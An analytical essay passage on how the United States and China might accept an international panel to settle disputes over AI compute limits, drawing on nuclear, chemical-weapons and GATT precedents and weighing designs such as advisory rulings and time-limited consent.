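In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, although the panel only assesses research and cannot judge any country's compliance. The resolution passed by 117 votes to 2. In Shenzhen, Trump likewise opposed global rules. He did propose in 2025 that an AI system help verify the ban on biological weapons, but using AI to inspect laboratories would not open AI itself to inspection.

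China speaks more favourably of international institutions. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports discussing an AI body within the United Nations, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Both proposals stress cooperation and sovereignty, and neither offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. Also in 2025, China and more than 30 other countries founded the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, which can help settle a dispute only if the parties agree.

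Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it would admit foreign inspectors to an AI data centre, let an outside expert count the compute in a training run, or accept a ruling on a compute limit. This silence is not a refusal, but their general statements are not encouraging, especially the American ones.

Their conduct in older fields is a little more promising. Both countries let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some civilian nuclear plants. As recognised nuclear powers, they don't have to, and both can withdraw plants from inspection. Both also admit inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, American law allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, a right the Convention does not grant. Nobody has tested this, because no country has ever requested one.

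If the United States and China led an AI agreement with many members, they might well accept a panel for everyone else's disputes and exempt themselves. The founding members have a similar position in the MIRI draft. Other states could still gain from such a panel, but some would resent the exemption, and the panel would not cover the largest training runs.

### Designs that ask for less consent

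A and B could instead make the panel easier to accept. Each of the following designs answers one objection and gives something up.

| Design | Why a wary state might accept it | What the parties give up |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding without a verdict | Nobody formally declares it guilty | An answer to what the facts mean under the agreement |
| Advisory rulings | It may lawfully decline to follow them | A duty to correct the breach |
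| Jointly approved experts | It can keep out judges it distrusts | A wide choice of experts, and possibly bold rulings |
| Narrow mandate | Military sites and sensitive subjects stay outside | Any ruling on what happens there |
| Time-limited consent | It can leave if the panel turns out badly | Deterrence after the consent expires |

Fact-finding without a verdict protects the accused state less than it seems to. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and the experts report that the main training phase used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, every government can conclude that the state exceeded the limit. The lack of a verdict matters only when the rule is unclear, as with B's synthetic data, and then A does not get the ruling it wanted. Still, a factual report would settle the dispute about utilisation, and A and B could use the same numbers to negotiate the rest.

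Advisory rulings have often settled disputes, even though the loser could reject them. Until 1995, a government that lost before a GATT panel could block the adoption of its report, so a ruling became binding only if the loser allowed it. The legal scholar Robert Hudec studied four decades of these disputes and found that about nine in ten valid complaints ended with the complainant at least partly satisfied. Results worsened in the 1980s as the disputes became more political. The stakes were mostly tariffs and subsidies, and governments may have dropped complaints they thought hopeless. In an AI dispute, B would be most likely to ignore advice in the cases that mattered most to A.

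Joint approval could leave very few candidates. Suppose that 50 people are qualified to audit a large training run and that each government rejects 70% of them. If the governments decide independently, only four or five people will be acceptable to both. The real number could be lower, because many of the best-qualified engineers work for American or Chinese AI companies, and each government is likely to distrust the experts the other prefers. That is another reason for A and B to choose their experts when they sign.

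Someone has to decide whether a case falls within a narrow mandate. If the panel decides, B may fear a repeat of what happened to China, when a tribunal heard a dispute China thought it had excluded. But B could keep out any case it wanted to avoid if the decision were its own. A list of named data centres would cause fewer arguments than a list of excluded subjects, and the nuclear inspections in both countries already work this way. However, a hidden run would take place at an unlisted site, outside the panel's mandate.

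Time limits reduce what a state risks by consenting. If a serious dispute has a 10% chance of arising each year, a state that consents for two years has a 19% chance of facing one, whereas a state that consents permanently will almost certainly face one eventually. But a state could wait for its consent to expire and then start a training run that takes only a month. The agreement can at least provide that consent covers every run that begins before the expiry date, and that nobody can shorten the term once it has started. The Nicaragua case shows that a court may enforce such a rule, but that a powerful state may leave anyway.

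The United States and China might combine these designs in a two-year trial in which engineers approved by both count the compute used at listed civilian data centres and report the totals without ruling on compliance. The inspections would be similar in form to those both countries already accept at nuclear and chemical plants, although greater commercial secrets would be at stake. They would not cover military clusters or undeclared sites, where each government has most reason to suspect the other.
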